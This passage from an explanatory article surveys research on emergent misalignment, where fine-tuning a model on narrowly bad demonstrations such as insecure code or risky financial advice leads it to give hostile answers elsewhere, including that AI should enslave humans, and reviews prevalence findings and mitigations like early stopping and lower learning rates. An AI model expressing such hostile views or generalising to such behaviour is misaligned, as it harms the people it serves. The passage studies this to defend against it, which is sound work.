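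In the second discovery, *emergent misalignment*, the demonstrations are visibly bad, but only in a narrow way. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The same code did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would write such code, and not just how to write it.

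This weakens the argument that a failed imitator will merely be incompetent. The model copied its demonstrations well but generalised to hostile behaviour that none of them contained.

Later studies agree that the effect is real but disagree on how common it is. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Differences in the training data or in the standard for "consistent" might explain why Llama, a smaller model, was so badly affected in the first study. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect also varies widely between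 questions, so the measured rate depends on which ones researchers ask. They could partly predict this variation from the model's internal activity before the harmful fine-tuning.

Screening the demonstrations doesn't remove all the risk, because the misaligned teacher's mathematics solutions still did harm after filtering. Developers can also test the model as it learns. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models usually mastered the intended task before they became misaligned. Stopping training at that point prevented the misalignment in most cases and kept more than 90% of the task performance. Some models can be fine-tuned only through a company's service, where customers can't choose when to stop. For these, a lower learning rate removed about three-quarters of the misalignment.
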